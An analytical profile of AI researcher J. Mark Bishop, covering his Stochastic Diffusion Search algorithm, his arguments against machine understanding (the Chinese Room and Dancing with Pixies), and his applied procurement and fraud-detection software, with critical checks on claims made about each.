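# J. Mark Bishop: a career from cybernetics at Reading to cognitive computing at Goldsmiths

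## Reading, 1980s to 2003: cybernetics and a new search algorithm

J. Mark Bishop is a British researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and emeritus Professor of Cognitive Computing at Goldsmiths, University of London. He took his doctorate at the University of Reading in 1989, joined the cybernetics faculty there, and moved to Goldsmiths in 2003. Cognitive computing is his name for a field that combines AI methods, their applications and the philosophy of AI. He invented a search algorithm, built commercial software for procurement and fraud detection, and argued for most of his career that computers understand nothing.

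At Goldsmiths he ran a master's course in cognitive computing and then directed the Tungsten Centre for Intelligent Data Analytics (TCIDA), which did commercially funded research. From 2010 to 2014 he chaired the AISB, the UK Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. He retired from Goldsmiths in 2020, according to AbeBooks' author biography, *J. Mark Bishop*, and became scientific adviser to FACT360, a company his former staff had founded.

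Much of this outline comes from Bishop himself, in an interview on the podcast Pondering AI and in speaker biographies such as We Make Future's *J. Mark Bishop*. Two university notices support parts of it. The University of Kent's announcement of a seminar, Bishop (2001), *Stochastic Diffusion Processes*, lists him in Reading's Department of Cybernetics in March 2001, and Goldsmiths' *Radical post-cognitivism* (2012) announces his inaugural lecture as a professor. His published biographies do not give his first degree or the dates of his lectureship at Reading.

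Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the subject in 1948, and its central idea is feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating accordingly, and a body regulates its temperature by sweating and shivering. This approach lets engineers study nerves and circuits together. The research of Kevin Warwick, Professor of Cybernetics at Reading, gives a sense of the department's range. *Author biographies* (2010), in the journal *Kybernetes*, lists his research areas as artificial intelligence, control, robotics and biomedical engineering.

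In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for simulating intelligent behaviour, from strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind and understand. If a program answers questions about a story, a defender of weak AI may value it as a model of how people answer such questions, while a defender of strong AI holds that the program understands the story. Bishop read Searle while working on his doctorate and stopped believing that machines could understand, but the algorithm he was developing depended only on the weak claim.

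His thesis, *Anarchic techniques for pattern classification*, dealt with neural networks and with the method now known as Stochastic Diffusion Search (SDS). He also presented the method in a three-page paper, "Stochastic searching networks", at a London conference on neural networks in 1989. *Stochastic Diffusion Search Review* (al-Rifaie and Bishop, 2013) traces the idea to Geoffrey Hinton's work on recognising three-dimensional objects. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, at any size or angle, so to recognise it a program must find the placement at which a stored model fits best. There may be a great many placements, and checking each in full is slow.

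### How the search works

SDS uses a population of simple programs called agents. Each agent holds one hypothesis, which starts as a random guess at where the target lies. The algorithm then repeats two phases.

In the test phase, each agent checks one randomly chosen part of its hypothesis. In a text search, it compares a single letter. An agent whose letter matches becomes active, and the others become inactive.

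In the diffusion phase, each inactive agent picks another agent at random. If that agent is active, the inactive one copies its hypothesis. Otherwise it picks a new hypothesis at random. Active agents keep their hypotheses and test another randomly chosen part in the next round. Good hypotheses therefore spread to more agents, and the largest cluster marks the answer.

Suppose the task is to find CARS in the string XCATSXCARSXX. A four-letter word can start at nine places. CATS matches CARS in three of four letters, so an agent at the place where CATS begins passes a one-letter test with probability 3/4. An agent at CARS always passes, and an agent at any of the other seven places always fails because no letters match.

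With 900 agents, about 100 start at each place. After the first test roughly 100 are active at CARS and 75 at CATS, which leaves 725 inactive. Of those 725, about 81 pick an active agent at CARS and copy it, and 60 copy one at CATS. The remaining 584 guess again, and about 65 of them land on each word. Some 245 agents now sit at CARS and 200 at CATS, and the next test removes a quarter of the second group. Carrying the averages forward gives these numbers:

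| After test | Active at CARS | Active at CATS | Inactive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 725 |
| 2 | 245 | 150 | 504 |
| 3 | 414 | 199 | 286 |
| 4 | 556 | 205 | 139 |
| 5 | 645 | 179 | 76 |
| 10 | 826 | 55 | 19 |

The near miss gains agents at first, because inactive agents copy it too. No agent compares the two words in full, but the near miss's group starts to shrink once too few inactive agents are left to replace the quarter it loses in every round.

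The method is wasteful for a string this short, since a full check of all nine places takes at most 36 letter comparisons and the agents make 900 in every round. Al-Rifaie and Bishop claim an advantage where a complete evaluation takes a lot of computation and can be split into parts that are tested separately. Their own worked example uses only four agents, which look for SIB in a string of 16 letters and have all found it by the fourth round.

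### What Nasuto and Bishop proved

For ten years nobody studied the properties of SDS systematically. Slawomir Nasuto then analysed them in his Reading doctoral thesis, *Resource allocation analysis of the stochastic diffusion search* (1999), and in a series of papers with Bishop. Nasuto and Bishop treated the search as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one.

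Their convergence proof, which al-Rifaie and Bishop reprint, has two cases. In the first, the search space contains a perfect copy of the target. An agent at that position cannot fail a test, so once every agent is there, none leaves. In any other state, agents can still move. The whole population therefore ends up on the target with probability 1, and the chance that it has not yet done so falls geometrically with the number of rounds.

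In the second case the best match is imperfect, and the guarantee is much weaker. Any agent can now fail a test, so the population never becomes fixed. Given enough time, every arrangement recurs, including the one in which no agent is active. Bishop's original stopping rule required the size of the largest cluster to stay permanently within a fixed range, and Nasuto and Bishop proved that with an imperfect match it never does. Only the average size of the largest cluster converges. In their conclusion, al-Rifaie and Bishop write that the mathematics proves convergence to the optimal solution "even in noisy search spaces", but this theorem doesn't establish that, because it covers only the largest cluster's average size, not its location.

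Some agents are always free to search elsewhere, so the population can follow a moving target, such as a face in a video.

How many agents gather on an imperfect match is the subject of Nasuto and Bishop (2002), in *Steady State Resource Allocation Analysis of the Stochastic Diffusion Search*. They assumed a noiseless space with a single object that resembles the target at all. Let p be the probability that an agent at this object fails its test, and let a be the share of agents that are active. In each round the cluster loses a fraction p of its members. It gains the inactive agents that pick an active one and then pass the test themselves, a share of (1 − a) × a × (1 − p). If random guesses hit the object so rarely that they can be ignored, gains and losses balance when

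a = (1 − 2p) / (1 − p).

This gives 89 per cent of the agents for p = 0.1, 75 per cent for p = 0.2 and zero for p = 0.5. When a cluster is small, almost every other agent is inactive, so each member attracts about one recruit per round. Member and recruit each survive the next test with probability 1 − p, so the cluster grows only if 2(1 − p) is greater than 1, which puts the threshold at p = 0.5.

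Nasuto and Bishop's full formula also counts lucky guesses, which blur the threshold a little. They checked it by running text searches with 1,000 agents and a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the right place, for 2,000 rounds, discarding the first 500. When tests failed 10 per cent of the time, an average of 889 agents were active, and the formula predicts 888. At 20 per cent both figures were 750. At 50 per cent the simulation gave 21 and the formula 31, a poor fit that they attributed to small fluctuations mattering more near the threshold. At 70 per cent fewer than one agent was active on average. Standard SDS therefore barely detects a target that matches the model in less than half its parts, unless the population is very large or a random guess has a fair chance of hitting the target.

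According to the full formula, if the string in the earlier example held CATS but no CARS, about 68 per cent of the agents would be active at CATS at any one time, because the string would contain no better match. A large cluster is therefore evidence of the best match available, which may still be the wrong word.

In a 1998 paper, Nasuto, Bishop and Lauria proved that when the search space is noiseless and contains the target, the running time stays roughly constant until the space reaches a critical size, then grows more slowly than the space does. In their review, al-Rifaie and Bishop report this result but elsewhere call the running time linear, or approximately linear, so the claim of slower-than-linear growth should be stated only with its conditions. They also measure convergence in rounds, which does not account for each round taking longer as the population grows on an ordinary computer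 that handles one agent at a time.

Nasuto extended the analysis of agent numbers to spaces with noise and spaces with two solutions. He found that SDS favours exploiting a good guess over exploring further, and he derived two variants that explore more. In "context-sensitive" SDS, an active agent that picks another active agent with the same hypothesis gives up its own and guesses again, which stops one cluster from drawing in all the agents. In the "context-free" variant, an active agent gives up its hypothesis whenever it picks another active agent, whatever that agent's hypothesis, and about half the population keeps exploring.

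Standard SDS also requires that any agent can communicate with any other, which is awkward to build in parallel hardware. In 2002 Bishop, Nasuto and their Reading colleague Kris de Meyer arranged the agents on a grid where each communicated only with its neighbours. Adding a few random long-distance links brought performance close to that of the fully connected version.

### Early applications

In 1992, Bishop and Philip Torr built a system that combined the search with a neural network to find the eyes in grey-scale photographs of faces. It located them accurately for everyone whose face had been in its training set, but its success rate on other people was a little over 60 per cent. In 1995, Grech-Cini used a similar hybrid in another Reading thesis to track lips in video in real time.

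The best-known early application is SENARIO, an autonomous wheelchair that used a laser scanner and a detailed map to work out its own position in a busy building. Beattie and Bishop described the localisation method in 1998. Each agent's hypothesis was a position on the map. There were far too many positions to sample directly, so the agents began with large cells. An agent that found evidence for a large cell moved to smaller cells inside it, and the search stopped when a stable group of agents held the same position at high enough resolution. Al-Rifaie and Bishop give no figure for how often the wheelchair located itself correctly.

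Trifork's *Prof J. Mark Bishop*, from about 2016, credits him with a longer list of applied projects: forecasting for the National Grid, face recognition for BT, colour physics for the textile and chemicals firm Courtaulds, and interplanetary mission planning for the European Space Agency. The same list appears in *Mark Bishop*, on the website of ICRAC, a campaign for robot arms control. Neither biography dates the projects or gives results, and both present the spacecraft work as an application of AI in general, so it can't safely be counted as a success for SDS. The link to SDS is firmer for the colour work, because We Make Future lists predicting colour recipes among the algorithm's uses.

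### Was it the first swarm intelligence algorithm?

In swarm intelligence, many simple agents solve a problem by interacting, with no central controller. Bishop said on Pondering AI that he had developed "the world's first swarm intelligence algorithm" during his doctorate. His algorithm predates the two most famous methods in the field. In 1991 and 1992, Marco Dorigo and his colleagues published the first ant algorithms, in which simulated ants leave trails that guide later ants towards short routes. In 1995, James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation, in which candidate solutions move through a space like a flock of birds.

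The term "swarm intelligence" is as old as SDS. Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang presented *Swarm Intelligence in Cellular Robotic Systems* at a NATO workshop in June 1989, and Blum and Gross (2015) credit Beni and his colleagues with the term's first use. They used it for groups of robots, and Bishop seems to have applied it to SDS later. He and Nasuto called SDS "a distributed agent-based system" in the abstract of their 2002 paper, and a swarm intelligence method in the revised version (Nasuto and Bishop, 2015).

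Bishop's own writing poses a harder problem for the claim. al-Rifaie and Bishop count genetic algorithms, which breed and mutate a population of candidate solutions, as swarm intelligence, though they admit that most of the field does not. John Holland's book on genetic algorithms appeared in 1975, so by that definition SDS was not the first swarm intelligence algorithm. By the usual, narrower definition Bishop has a good case, provided that SDS counts as swarm intelligence. Researchers published by Taylor & Francis class SDS as a physics-based method, alongside simulated annealing, which is modelled on the cooling of metal.

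Although SDS came early, it did not become a standard tool. Ant colony and particle swarm methods became far more prominent, and much of the later work on SDS came from Reading and Goldsmiths, where Mohammad Majid al-Rifaie applied it to bone scans and computer-generated drawings. The 2013 review lists about eight groups with no obvious tie to either university, most of them with a single paper. Whitaker and Hurley used SDS in 2002 to choose sites for wireless transmitters, and others applied it to voting rules, online advertising and furnishing virtual rooms. Liu and Ma reported in 2011 that a version of SDS beat both ant colony and particle swarm methods on the quadratic knapsack problem, where the value of packing one item depends on which other items are packed.

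## The case against machine understanding, 1989 to 2014

Searle's Chinese Room argument turned Bishop from an advocate of AI into a sceptic, and he told Pondering AI that it had shaped the rest of his career. He later edited the main collection of essays about it and devised his own argument about whether computers can feel.

### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, researchers at Yale University wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. The programs used Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's "scripts", which list what normally happens in a familiar setting. In a restaurant script, a customer comes in, reads a menu and orders a meal, so the program can fill in steps that a story leaves out. Some people in the laboratory said the programs understood the stories. Searle, whom the laboratory had invited to speak, thought this was nonsense and answered with a thought experiment.

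In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Bishop retells Searle's Chinese room argument in detail. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with three piles of paper covered in Chinese characters. He follows a rule book in English to match the characters by shape and choose which ones to hand out in response to the third pile. The people outside know that the first pile is a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions, and that Searle is handing out answers. With good enough rules, his answers look to them as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about stories in English equally well, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

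The formal version has three premises. Programs are formal, specifying operations on symbols by shape alone (syntax). Minds have content, because thoughts are about things (semantics). Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and Searle uses the room to support this third premise. Together they imply that programs are not minds and that computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, is false. The argument covers neural networks as well as scripts, because Searle could also work through a network's arithmetic from a rule book. It does not rule out all thinking machines, since Searle regarded the brain as one and allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too.

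The best-known answer, the systems reply, came from Berkeley. Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the papers, and according to this reply the whole system understands the story. Searle responded in his 1980 paper that he could memorise the rules and do all the matching in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can still argue that if Searle's brain ran the memorised program, it might support a second, Chinese-speaking mind to which he had no access, and his own failure to understand would be no evidence about that mind.

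Bishop supports Searle with an example in which someone passes a joke in Chinese into the room. Searle correctly hands back the characters for "ha ha" without knowing it was a joke, but when he reads the same joke in English, he finds it funny. Bishop takes this to show that real understanding has a felt component, which is missing in the Chinese case. The example has the same weakness as Searle's response, since nobody who defends the systems reply thinks Searle himself gets the joke. Bishop needed an argument about consciousness to show that the system feels no amusement.

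### *Views into the Chinese Room*

He published one in *Views into the Chinese Room*, which he edited with John Preston, a philosopher at Reading. Oxford University Press published the book in 2002 to mark the argument's 21st anniversary. Bishop said on Pondering AI that he had recruited ten leading cognitive and AI scientists and ten leading philosophers. The book consists of Preston's introduction and nineteen essays, the first by Searle. Anthony Freeman pointed out in *Output* (Times Higher Education, 2003) that some of the material was not new. Ned Block and Roger Penrose reused published material, and Terry Winograd lightly revised a commentary on Searle he had written in 1979 and finished too late for the original journal.

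Most contributors criticised the argument, for different reasons. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and Stuart Eisenstadt proposed tests of understanding such as translation and question answering, and described programs that they thought passed. John Haugeland argued that Searle in the room plays the part of a computer's central processor, so his failure to understand doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand. Larry Hauser objected that a person can understand something without feeling that he does. Georges Rey thought the rule book far too simple, since a real speaker's mind also connects words to perception, memory and much else. Winograd believed the question had no answer, because the word "understand" has a clear use for people and for pencil sharpeners, but not for computers.

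Searle had fewer supporters. Selmer Bringsjord and Ron Noel used evidence from real robots to strengthen his case. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that first published Searle's paper, had meant to refute it, but found the other attempts so bad that he defended it instead. Penrose also denied that minds are computers, but disagreed with Searle about why. He relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. Mathematicians can see some of the unprovable truths, he argued, so they are not following such rules. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo who reviewed the book, replied that a person or a computer could use two formal systems, one to establish what the other can't prove.

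Freeman called the book "an excellent gathering of scholars" and regretted the absence of Daniel Dennett, Searle's chief adversary. Rapaport, who sided with the computationalists, still recommended it as a good place to explore the issues. Freeman also counted Bishop among Searle's critics, saying that he questioned the claim that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. Freeman misread Bishop's chapter, which quotes the claim with approval and depends on it.

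Bishop said on Pondering AI that "if not half, a significant number" of the contributors doubted that Searle had succeeded, but that reading all their essays had left him convinced by Searle's argument. Preston wrote in his introduction that there was still "little agreement about exactly how the argument goes wrong" among its critics.

### Dancing with Pixies

Bishop's own chapter grew out of his irritation with a colleague, Kevin Warwick. Warwick had built a set of small robots, the "Seven Dwarves", that learned not to bump into one another. Their neural networks had about as many artificial neurons as a slug has real ones, and Warwick liked to say that the robots were as conscious as a slug. Bishop found such remarks "a little bizarre" and worked out what they implied.

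His argument, which he called Dancing with Pixies, is a reductio ad absurdum. It starts from the assumption that running the right program produces consciousness, in the sense of felt experience such as seeing red, and ends in panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere. It adapts a proof by Hilary Putnam, who had done more than anyone to establish the computational theory of mind in the 1960s and turned against it in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. The steps set out by Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, are roughly these:

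1. Suppose that a robot is conscious for a certain period purely because its computer runs a certain program.
2. The robot receives one particular series of inputs during that period. Given those inputs, the run is a single, finite series of computational states.
3. The hardware makes no difference, so anything that goes through the same series of states has the same experience.
4. Any open physical system, such as a rock, passes through physical states that someone can map onto that series.
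5. The rock therefore has the robot's experience.

Bishop explains the second and fourth steps with a simple machine of Alan Turing's. A wheel has three positions, q1, q2 and q3, and clicks on to the next one every second unless a brake holds it still. If nobody knows what the brake will do, there are 1,024 possible sequences of braking over just ten seconds. Once the braking is known, there is only one history. Suppose the brake is on for the first click and off afterwards. A car's mileage counter can then reproduce the wheel's history, with the help of this table:

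| Counter reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel position | q1 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 |

A robot's program has vastly more states than the wheel, but it only needs a longer table. Bishop then replaces the counter with a rock, using Putnam's principle that every ordinary object receives gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks and so is never in exactly the same total state twice. The rock's states can therefore replace the counter's readings. A different table would match the same rock to a different program, so the rock would have every possible experience, and there would be "little pixies dancing everywhere".

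Douglas Hofstadter had objected in 1981 that mappings of this kind are not science, because nobody can write the table until the program has run. Bishop replies that every computer depends on a convention that links its physical states to symbols. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, give the example of a circuit whose output is 5 volts only when both of its inputs are 5 volts. The circuit computes "and" if 5 volts stands for "true", but "or" if 0 volts does. This is a good answer to the charge that such tables are illegitimate, but the two cases still differ. An engineer chooses a voltage convention once and it works for every later input, whereas the rock's table already contains the whole result and can be written only after somebody has run the program.

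### Chalmers's objection and Bishop's rejoinder

The philosopher David Chalmers had answered Putnam before Bishop wrote. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argued that a program determines what a machine would do on other inputs as well as what it does. If someone had released the brake on the first click, Turing's wheel would have moved, but the mileage counter would have carried on as before. The counter copies one run and does not carry out the wheel's program. Philosophers call such facts about what would have happened counterfactuals. Chalmers wrote that something without them, such as a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life, could go through the right states without being a cognitive system.

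Chalmers also repaired part of Putnam's proof. He showed that an object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings carries out every program that takes no input, because the dial's other settings supply the states that the actual run leaves out. He thought this was harmless, since a program without input never branches and is a poor model of a mind. To carry out a program with input, the object also needs the right outward behaviour and a memory that records every input, which rules out rocks.

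Even this repaired version had the odd result that a device which always outputs zero, if given a dial and an input memory, would count as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero. Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter test, which very few objects pass. In this test, a program's states have many components, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the object. The regions must also affect one another as the program specifies.

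Bishop accepts that copying all the branches of even a trivial program would soon take more states than there are atoms in the known universe, so he claims less than Putnam did and maps only a single run. At conferences in Brussels in 2000 and North Carolina in 2001, he and Chalmers discussed whether a single run is enough. Bishop's rejoinder appeared in December 2002.

The rejoinder borrows one of Chalmers's own methods. Chalmers had imagined replacing the neurons in a brain one by one with chips that do the same job, and argued that experience could neither fade nor suddenly vanish during the process. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a conscious robot that looks at a red square. Its program has branches for other inputs, which never run while the square stays in view. An engineer deletes one unused branch, then another, until the program is a single fixed series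 of steps. The robot reports red throughout. If counterfactuals matter to experience, its experience of red must fade or stop at some point, although each deletion removes only code that was not running. Bishop thinks it implausible that idle code could affect what the robot feels.

Chalmers objected that the stripped-down robot no longer responds to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replied by imagining a fault that freezes the original robot's image memory on red. The robot then reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program is intact and receives data in the usual form. Its experience of red should therefore continue, Bishop argued, like a hallucination. This reply fails because the faulty robot still has all its branches and would report green if its image memory held green. Chalmers had already dealt with such cases in 1996, when he discussed people who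 receive no sensory input. Their brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex, so the counterfactuals still hold at that later stage of processing.

The deletion argument is harder to answer. Tim Maudlin had raised a related problem in 1989, and Chalmers conceded in a note that it needed a full treatment. Ron Chrisley replied to Bishop directly in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a 2006 talk at a consciousness conference in Tucson. He argued that two systems that would behave differently on other inputs must also differ physically now, and that ordinary physical explanation depends on such dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because of the way its molecules are bonded. Deleting a branch changes the robot physically, so a physicalist can consistently say that the robot's experience changes too. Chrisley added that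 Bishop's reasoning would prove too much, since it would mean that computational states cannot explain anything, including what computers do.

Rapaport objected more simply that an object can do part of what a thinking machine does without thinking. In his chapter, Bishop answers a similar point from Peter Fletcher, a lecturer at Keele University. He says that recognising a word may require the ability to respond differently to other words, but having an experience does not. That is plausible for a sensation such as pain, but it is the point on which he and Chalmers disagree.

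Bishop has shown that a computationalist must accept the strange conclusion that a robot's present experience depends partly on code that is not currently running. He has not shown that such dependence is impossible, and anyone who accepts it can deny that rocks are conscious, because a rock has none of the robot's dispositions. The argument therefore works against the view that a bare series of states is enough for consciousness, which Chalmers also rejects, but not against Chalmers's own theory. When Bishop and Nasuto restated the Pixies argument in 2026, they did not mention the objection about counterfactuals.

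### Goldsmiths and the alternatives to computation

Bishop joined Goldsmiths in 2003 as a Reader, a rank just below professor, and his master's course there included the philosophy of AI. He held the chair in cognitive computing by 2010, when *Author biographies* listed him with that title, but the year of his appointment is uncertain.

He did not give his inaugural lecture until 13 March 2012. According to the abstract Goldsmiths published, he planned to argue that the computational metaphor had united AI and cognitive science for most of 60 years, and that newer statistical methods had since overtaken models of thinking as a way to solve hard engineering problems. He planned to end with a theory of mind based on "embodied interactions" instead of "abstract computations".

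Bishop's first alternative to the computational view came in the late 1990s, when he and Nasuto proposed that neurons are better understood as communicating with one another than as computing, much as the agents in SDS pass on their hypotheses. They later described a network of spiking artificial neurons that carries out SDS. Part of their case was that ordinary neural networks represent things as points in a geometric space, where distance stands for similarity, although many things have no natural order or distance. Bishop repeats this criticism and asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" would be.

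As a prediction about engineering, this has aged badly. Large language models do turn words into points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where words of similar meaning lie close together, and Bishop himself called what they can do "astonishing" on Pondering AI. The communication model is also open to the Chinese Room argument, because SDS is an algorithm that Searle could carry out by hand without understanding what he was searching for.

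According to his ICRAC biography, editing the Chinese Room book led Bishop to look beyond the brain. He took up the "4Es", a family of theories (embodied, enactive, ecological and embedded) that explain the mind through a living body's interactions with its surroundings, including its culture. The biography calls him one of the early pioneers of this approach, which is generous, since Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch had published its founding book, *The Embodied Mind*, in 1991. Bishop told Pondering AI that his talks usually drew heated reactions, and that people often assumed he must believe in something supernatural. The 4Es gave him an answer, because they let him reject computation and still offer a scientific account of the mind.

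Searle had answered the "robot reply", which proposes giving the program a body, in 1980. He said that a camera would only bring the man in the room more symbols, and that motors would only carry out the symbols the man handed back. Nasuto and Bishop took this further in a 2011 paper on what they called zombie mice. In their later summary, an engineer makes and assembles the parts of a "tin-can robot", and nothing that happens to the robot matters to it. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself, a property biologists call autopoiesis, and an animal has to keep finding food to exist. Food and danger therefore mean something to the animal. A zombie mouse would do everything a real mouse does, but would have no stake in the outcome and no experience.

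Bishop and Nasuto say that living tissue alone does not solve the problem. Nasuto, Warwick and their colleagues grew rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a mobile robot, so that the neurons received signals from its sensors and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of understanding or independent agency, and conclude that the missing ingredient was the metabolism of a whole organism. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because a computationalist would not expect a dish of neurons without a brain's organisation to understand anything either.

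Their positive theory also seems to imply that bacteria are conscious, because it treats consciousness as an intrinsic property of living organisation. Conscious bacteria are much less far-fetched than conscious rocks, but the implication is awkward because Bishop's main objection to computationalism was that it made too many things conscious. The theory does leave open the possibility of a conscious artificial system that maintains itself in the right way.

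Bishop and Andrew Martin edited *Contemporary Sensorimotor Theory*, a collection published in 2014. In sensorimotor theory, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë set out in 2001, perception is a skill. To see a tomato as round is partly to know how the view would change if you walked around it. This is knowledge of counterfactuals, and Chrisley had linked his defence of computationalism to the theory in 2006. A sensorimotor theorist can say that the perceiver's expectations are physically present in the brain even when he stands still. But a computationalist can say much the same about a robot's unused branches, so it is hard to see how Bishop could accept this answer for the perceiver but not for the robot.

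He later applied these ideas to theatre. In 2018 he edited *Embodied Cognition, Acting and Performance* with the performance scholar Experience Bryon and two others. The collection examines how actors and their teachers can use theories of the embodied mind.

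## Applied AI, 2006 to 2026: SpendInsight, TCIDA and FACT360

While arguing that computers understand nothing, Bishop helped build software that had to recognise when two descriptions meant the same thing. In 2006 Goldsmiths and Reading began three related projects with @UK PLC, a small online purchasing company. The projects were part of Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, a British scheme in which academics supervise graduates working inside a company. One ran from July 2006 to August 2009 under Bishop and Sebastian Danicic, a Goldsmiths computer scientist who studied how to tell whether two programs are equivalent.

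The result was SpendInsight, which @UK launched as a commercial service in 2011. According to cloudBuy, the name @UK later took, SpendInsight shows buyers where they have paid different prices for the same item, which purchases fell outside an agreed contract, and where a cheaper product would do the same job.

Most of the detail about the universities' role comes from *SpendInsight*, a case study that Goldsmiths submitted to a national assessment of research. Universities write such case studies to show that their research has had effects outside academia, so the claims of impact in *SpendInsight* need checking against other sources.

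### How SpendInsight matched products

Two purchase orders might list the same product as "BD Plasticpak 50ml syringes" and "50 millilitre B D Plasticpak syringe". A program that compares the text letter by letter treats these as different products, so it can't detect whether somebody paid too much. SpendInsight dealt with this in three stages.

Purchase records come from many sources, in different layouts and often with gaps, so the software first converted them all to a single layout.

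It then removed duplicates by applying rules. One rule might change "millilitre" to "ml", and another might remove the space in "B D". The software repeated its rules until none of them changed anything, because one change can make another possible. For example, "50 millilitre" has to become "50 ml" before a rule can shorten it to "50ml". This approach grew out of Danicic's work on software testing. Testers make small changes to a program to see whether their tests catch them, but some changes don't affect what the program does. Detecting those changes is similar to detecting product descriptions that differ only in wording.

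Finally, the software sorted products into classes, so that it could suggest a cheaper alternative from another maker. It treated each description as a "bag of words", ignoring their order. People had sorted a set of products by hand, and the software used these to calculate how likely each word was to appear in each class. Suppose that syringes and needles are equally common, and that the hand-sorted examples give these invented figures:

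| Word | Share of syringe descriptions | Share of needle descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BD | 40% | 40% |
| Plasticpak | 30% | 1% |
| 50ml | 10% | 1% |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.012 for syringes and 0.00004 for needles, so the item is 300 times more likely to be a syringe than a needle. "BD" makes no difference, because it is equally common in both classes. This is the simplest kind of Bayesian classifier. SpendInsight combined a Bayesian classifier with a decision tree, which sorts items through a series of questions.

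In its case study, Goldsmiths cited *Views into the Chinese Room* as background research and claimed that Bishop's critique of formal systems "informs" the software, but it didn't identify a step that depends on that critique. The software's rewriting rules and word counts work on symbols by shape alone, as Searle does in his room. SpendInsight fits Bishop's view that AI can be useful without understanding anything, but a team that didn't share that view could also have built it.

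### The £500 million

According to We Make Future's biography of Bishop, the UK's National Audit Office used his team's research to identify £500 million of potential savings in the health service. The audit office, which examines public spending for Parliament, had studied how England's 165 hospital trusts bought consumables such as gloves, dressings and replacement joints. In *The procurement of consumables by NHS acute and Foundation trusts* (2011), it estimated that trusts could save at least £500 million, "around 10 per cent" of the £4.6 billion they spent each year.

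The auditors derived that figure from a suggestion by Buying Solutions, a government purchasing agency, not from the software. The agency had suggested that central departments could get discounts of 10 to 30 per cent on products such as paper and computer hardware by standardising their orders and committing to large volumes. The auditors applied the bottom of that range to all hospital consumables. Ten per cent of £4.6 billion is only £460 million, which they rounded up to "at least £500 million".

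The software's own result was much smaller. @UK held about 9 million transactions from 61 trusts, and its system assigned every line of every purchase order to a product code. As the National Audit Office explained in a separate methodology paper, @UK then compared the price on each line with three others:

- a benchmark, usually the median of what different trusts had paid in the same three months
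- the lowest price the same trust had paid over 12 months
- the price in any contract the trust could have used

@UK added up the largest saving for each transaction and got £33 million, or 3.3 per cent of the £1 billion these trusts had spent on the products in question. Applying the same percentage to all trusts gave £150 million, or about £900,000 per trust.

Even this figure is uncertain. The auditors said the cheaper prices were available at the time of purchase, but the lowest price a trust paid in a year might have come months later. Matching errors could also create false savings, for instance if the software treated a single item and a box of ten as the same product. The benchmark test left out products whose average price was more than 1.5 times the lowest, which probably removed some of these errors, but the methodology paper gives no error rate for the matching. But the auditors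 also thought the trusts in their sample might be more efficient than most, in which case £150 million would be too low.

The audit office credited @UK's "in-house artificial intelligence system" without naming SpendInsight or Goldsmiths. Goldsmiths, citing a trade magazine, identified the system as SpendInsight. This identification is plausible, although the auditors did their fieldwork in 2010, the year before the commercial launch. If it is correct, Bishop's team can take some credit for the £150 million estimate and for the evidence of disorganised buying behind the larger estimate. The 61 trusts bought 652 types of glove and 1,751 types of cannula, and about 66,000 products varied in price.

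Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took up the findings in *The procurement of consumables by National Health Service acute and Foundation Trusts*, published in May 2011, and Wired-Gov's notice of the report repeated the £500 million estimate. According to Goldsmiths, the committee wanted standard barcodes on all products by April 2014. These would have made much of SpendInsight's matching unnecessary. The Department of Health had put barcodes in its draft strategy before the audit office reported, so the analysis supported a change that officials were already planning. We Make Future's claim that the result "informed funding policy for the NHS" goes beyond this evidence, which concerns purchasing.

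Hospitals reported savings far smaller than either estimate. Goldsmiths lists £300,000 at Basingstoke and North Hampshire and £100,000 at Royal Berkshire, but 382 organisations had used the software and most kept their data confidential, so the true total may be much higher. Goldsmiths' source for the Royal Berkshire figure is a case study that @UK included in a bid for government business. Unchecked savings are a wider problem in the health service. The National Audit Office's *NHS Supply Chain and efficiencies in procurement* found that nobody had validated the more than £2.4 billion that the service's national supplier later reported saving.

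Visa licensed the SpendInsight technology, as did Tungsten Corporation, an electronic invoicing company that joined London's AIM stock market in October 2013. Goldsmiths credits the two licences with an immediate 500 per cent rise in @UK's value, though this reflects investors' hopes rather than how much the software saved its users.

### From online fraud to TCIDA

Bishop's group used a similar statistical method against fraud on an e-commerce website. Goldsmiths' *TCIDA funded projects* describes the work but gives no date. The team first looked for suspicious patterns in how customers moved through the site. When they studied known cases, they found that many fraudsters had opened several accounts, which often shared an email address, delivery address or username.

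The system therefore scored each detail of a transaction by how closely it was tied to known fraud and how common it was among other customers. An address that appeared in one confirmed fraud and almost nowhere else would count far more than one that thousands of honest customers shared. The system combined the scores into a likelihood of fraud and updated them whenever a supplier reported a new case.

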